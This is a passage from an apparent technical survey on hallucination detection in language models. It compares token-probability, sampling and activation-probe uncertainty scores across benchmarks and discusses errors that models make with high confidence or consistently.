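| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

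Simple token scores worked best on very short answers. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, sequence probability was the best score for Stable LM and the second best for Mistral. It was also second best for Mistral on CoQA, where answers average about four tokens. On school mathematics, sequence probability did clearly worse than the best methods. On news summaries, most token scores had a PRR near or below zero.

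The advantage of sampling on long outputs may be smaller than it appears in the table. AlignScore's training included natural language inference, the same task the similarity score relies on, so the two may make the same errors. On translation, the inference-based scores clearly performed best when AlignScore was the grader. With COMET, a metric built for translation, no method was clearly best overall, and simple token scores were the best for Mistral. The rows of the table also mix different tasks, so the decline in token scores isn't due to length alone.

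In a later comparison with the same toolkit, token scores did better even on longer outputs. In their CoCoA experiments, Vashurin and colleagues also scored the most probable of several sampled answers, using three newer or different base models. Length-normalised probability beat semantic entropy for every model on every kind of task. Its PRR was 0.56 to 0.69 on translation, against 0.41 to 0.44 for semantic entropy, and 0.28 to 0.46 on summaries, against 0.13 to 0.19. Whether long outputs need sampling therefore depends on the models and on which answer the system returns.

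The 2024 benchmark also tested scores for single claims in biographies written in four languages. For Mistral in English, claim-conditioned probability (CCP) had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for sequence probability. For Yi 6B in Chinese, CCP had an AUROC of 0.61 and sequence probability 0.51. GPT-4 graded the claims, and its grades matched human labels on 98% of a sample in English but only 89% in Arabic, Russian and Chinese. Grading errors could therefore explain some of the weaker results outside English.

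Bouchard and Chauhan likewise found that the ranking of the scores varied considerably between datasets. They recommend a weighted average of several scores, with weights fitted to graded answers from the intended use, and report that it usually outperformed each individual score. For choosing a single score, a few hundred graded answers to real prompts are a better basis than rank on a public benchmark.

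### Errors made with high confidence

No threshold can separate a wrong answer from right answers with the same score. If a model gives a false date a probability of 0.99, a threshold high enough to flag it will also flag every right answer that scores 0.99 or lower. Estimates of how common these high-confidence errors are vary widely, largely because researchers define confidence differently.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked at questions that a model answers correctly when asked directly but gets wrong after a harmless change to the prompt. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. The models made 9% to 43% of these errors with high certainty, depending on the model, dataset and measure of certainty. For the base version of Mistral, this share averaged 18% on TriviaQA and 40% on Natural Questions when certainty was measured by the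 first token's probability.

These figures exclude errors on questions the model couldn't answer at all, so they aren't shares of all errors. "High certainty" here means a score above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a set with equal numbers of each. That threshold can be well below 1. Simhi and colleagues used equal numbers because the natural mix, which had fewer errors, gave lower thresholds, which made more errors count as certain.

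Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, call an error confident if the model states it without expressing doubt, whatever its token probabilities. They tested seven uncertainty-based detectors on factual answers by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Rewording the question or changing the settings corrected some errors, while others persisted throughout. The detectors missed 36% of the correctable errors and 34% of the persistent ones.

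Kim and colleagues then repeated the labelling with an added instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The share of wrongly answered questions with persistent, confidently stated errors fell from 36% to 4%, mostly because the model now expressed doubt at least once on those questions. On average, the detectors missed half of the remaining persistent errors. Miss rates varied greatly between detectors and depend on each one's threshold, so these averages are only a rough guide. Several detectors use the model's activations or compare samples, so the figures don't measure token probabilities alone.

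*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found a similar pattern in recent commercial models used as judges. The wrong verdicts of GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol were most common in the highest range of confidence, much like their correct ones. Another model, clef, made only 10% of its errors with a confidence of 0.9 or more. High confidence is therefore not a good reason to trust a verdict from either GPT-6 model.

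*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) classes an error as confident, or self-consistent, if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer. The study compared Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors, which sampling can't reveal, therefore made up a growing share of errors as models got larger. If this continues, a detector that catches 80% of one model's errors will catch a smaller share of the errors made by a more accurate successor.

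Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on the two kinds of error separately. The table shows AUROC averaged over two datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. "Probability" is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and the probes are small networks that take a model's activations as input and are trained on graded answers.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
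|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the model's own activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probes of two models combined | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy necessarily fails on self-consistent errors, because Tan and colleagues selected errors whose samples all agree. Token probability was not bound to fail in this way, but it still did only slightly better than guessing. The probes did better, which shows that the activations contain some information about these errors that the output probabilities lack.

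A second model helps because it often doesn't make the same mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors. The combined detector passes the first model's answer through the second model once and uses the activations of both, so it needs no extra samples, but it does need open-weight models and graded answers for training. It did less well when Tan and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, although the second model still improved the detection of self-consistent errors in every case.
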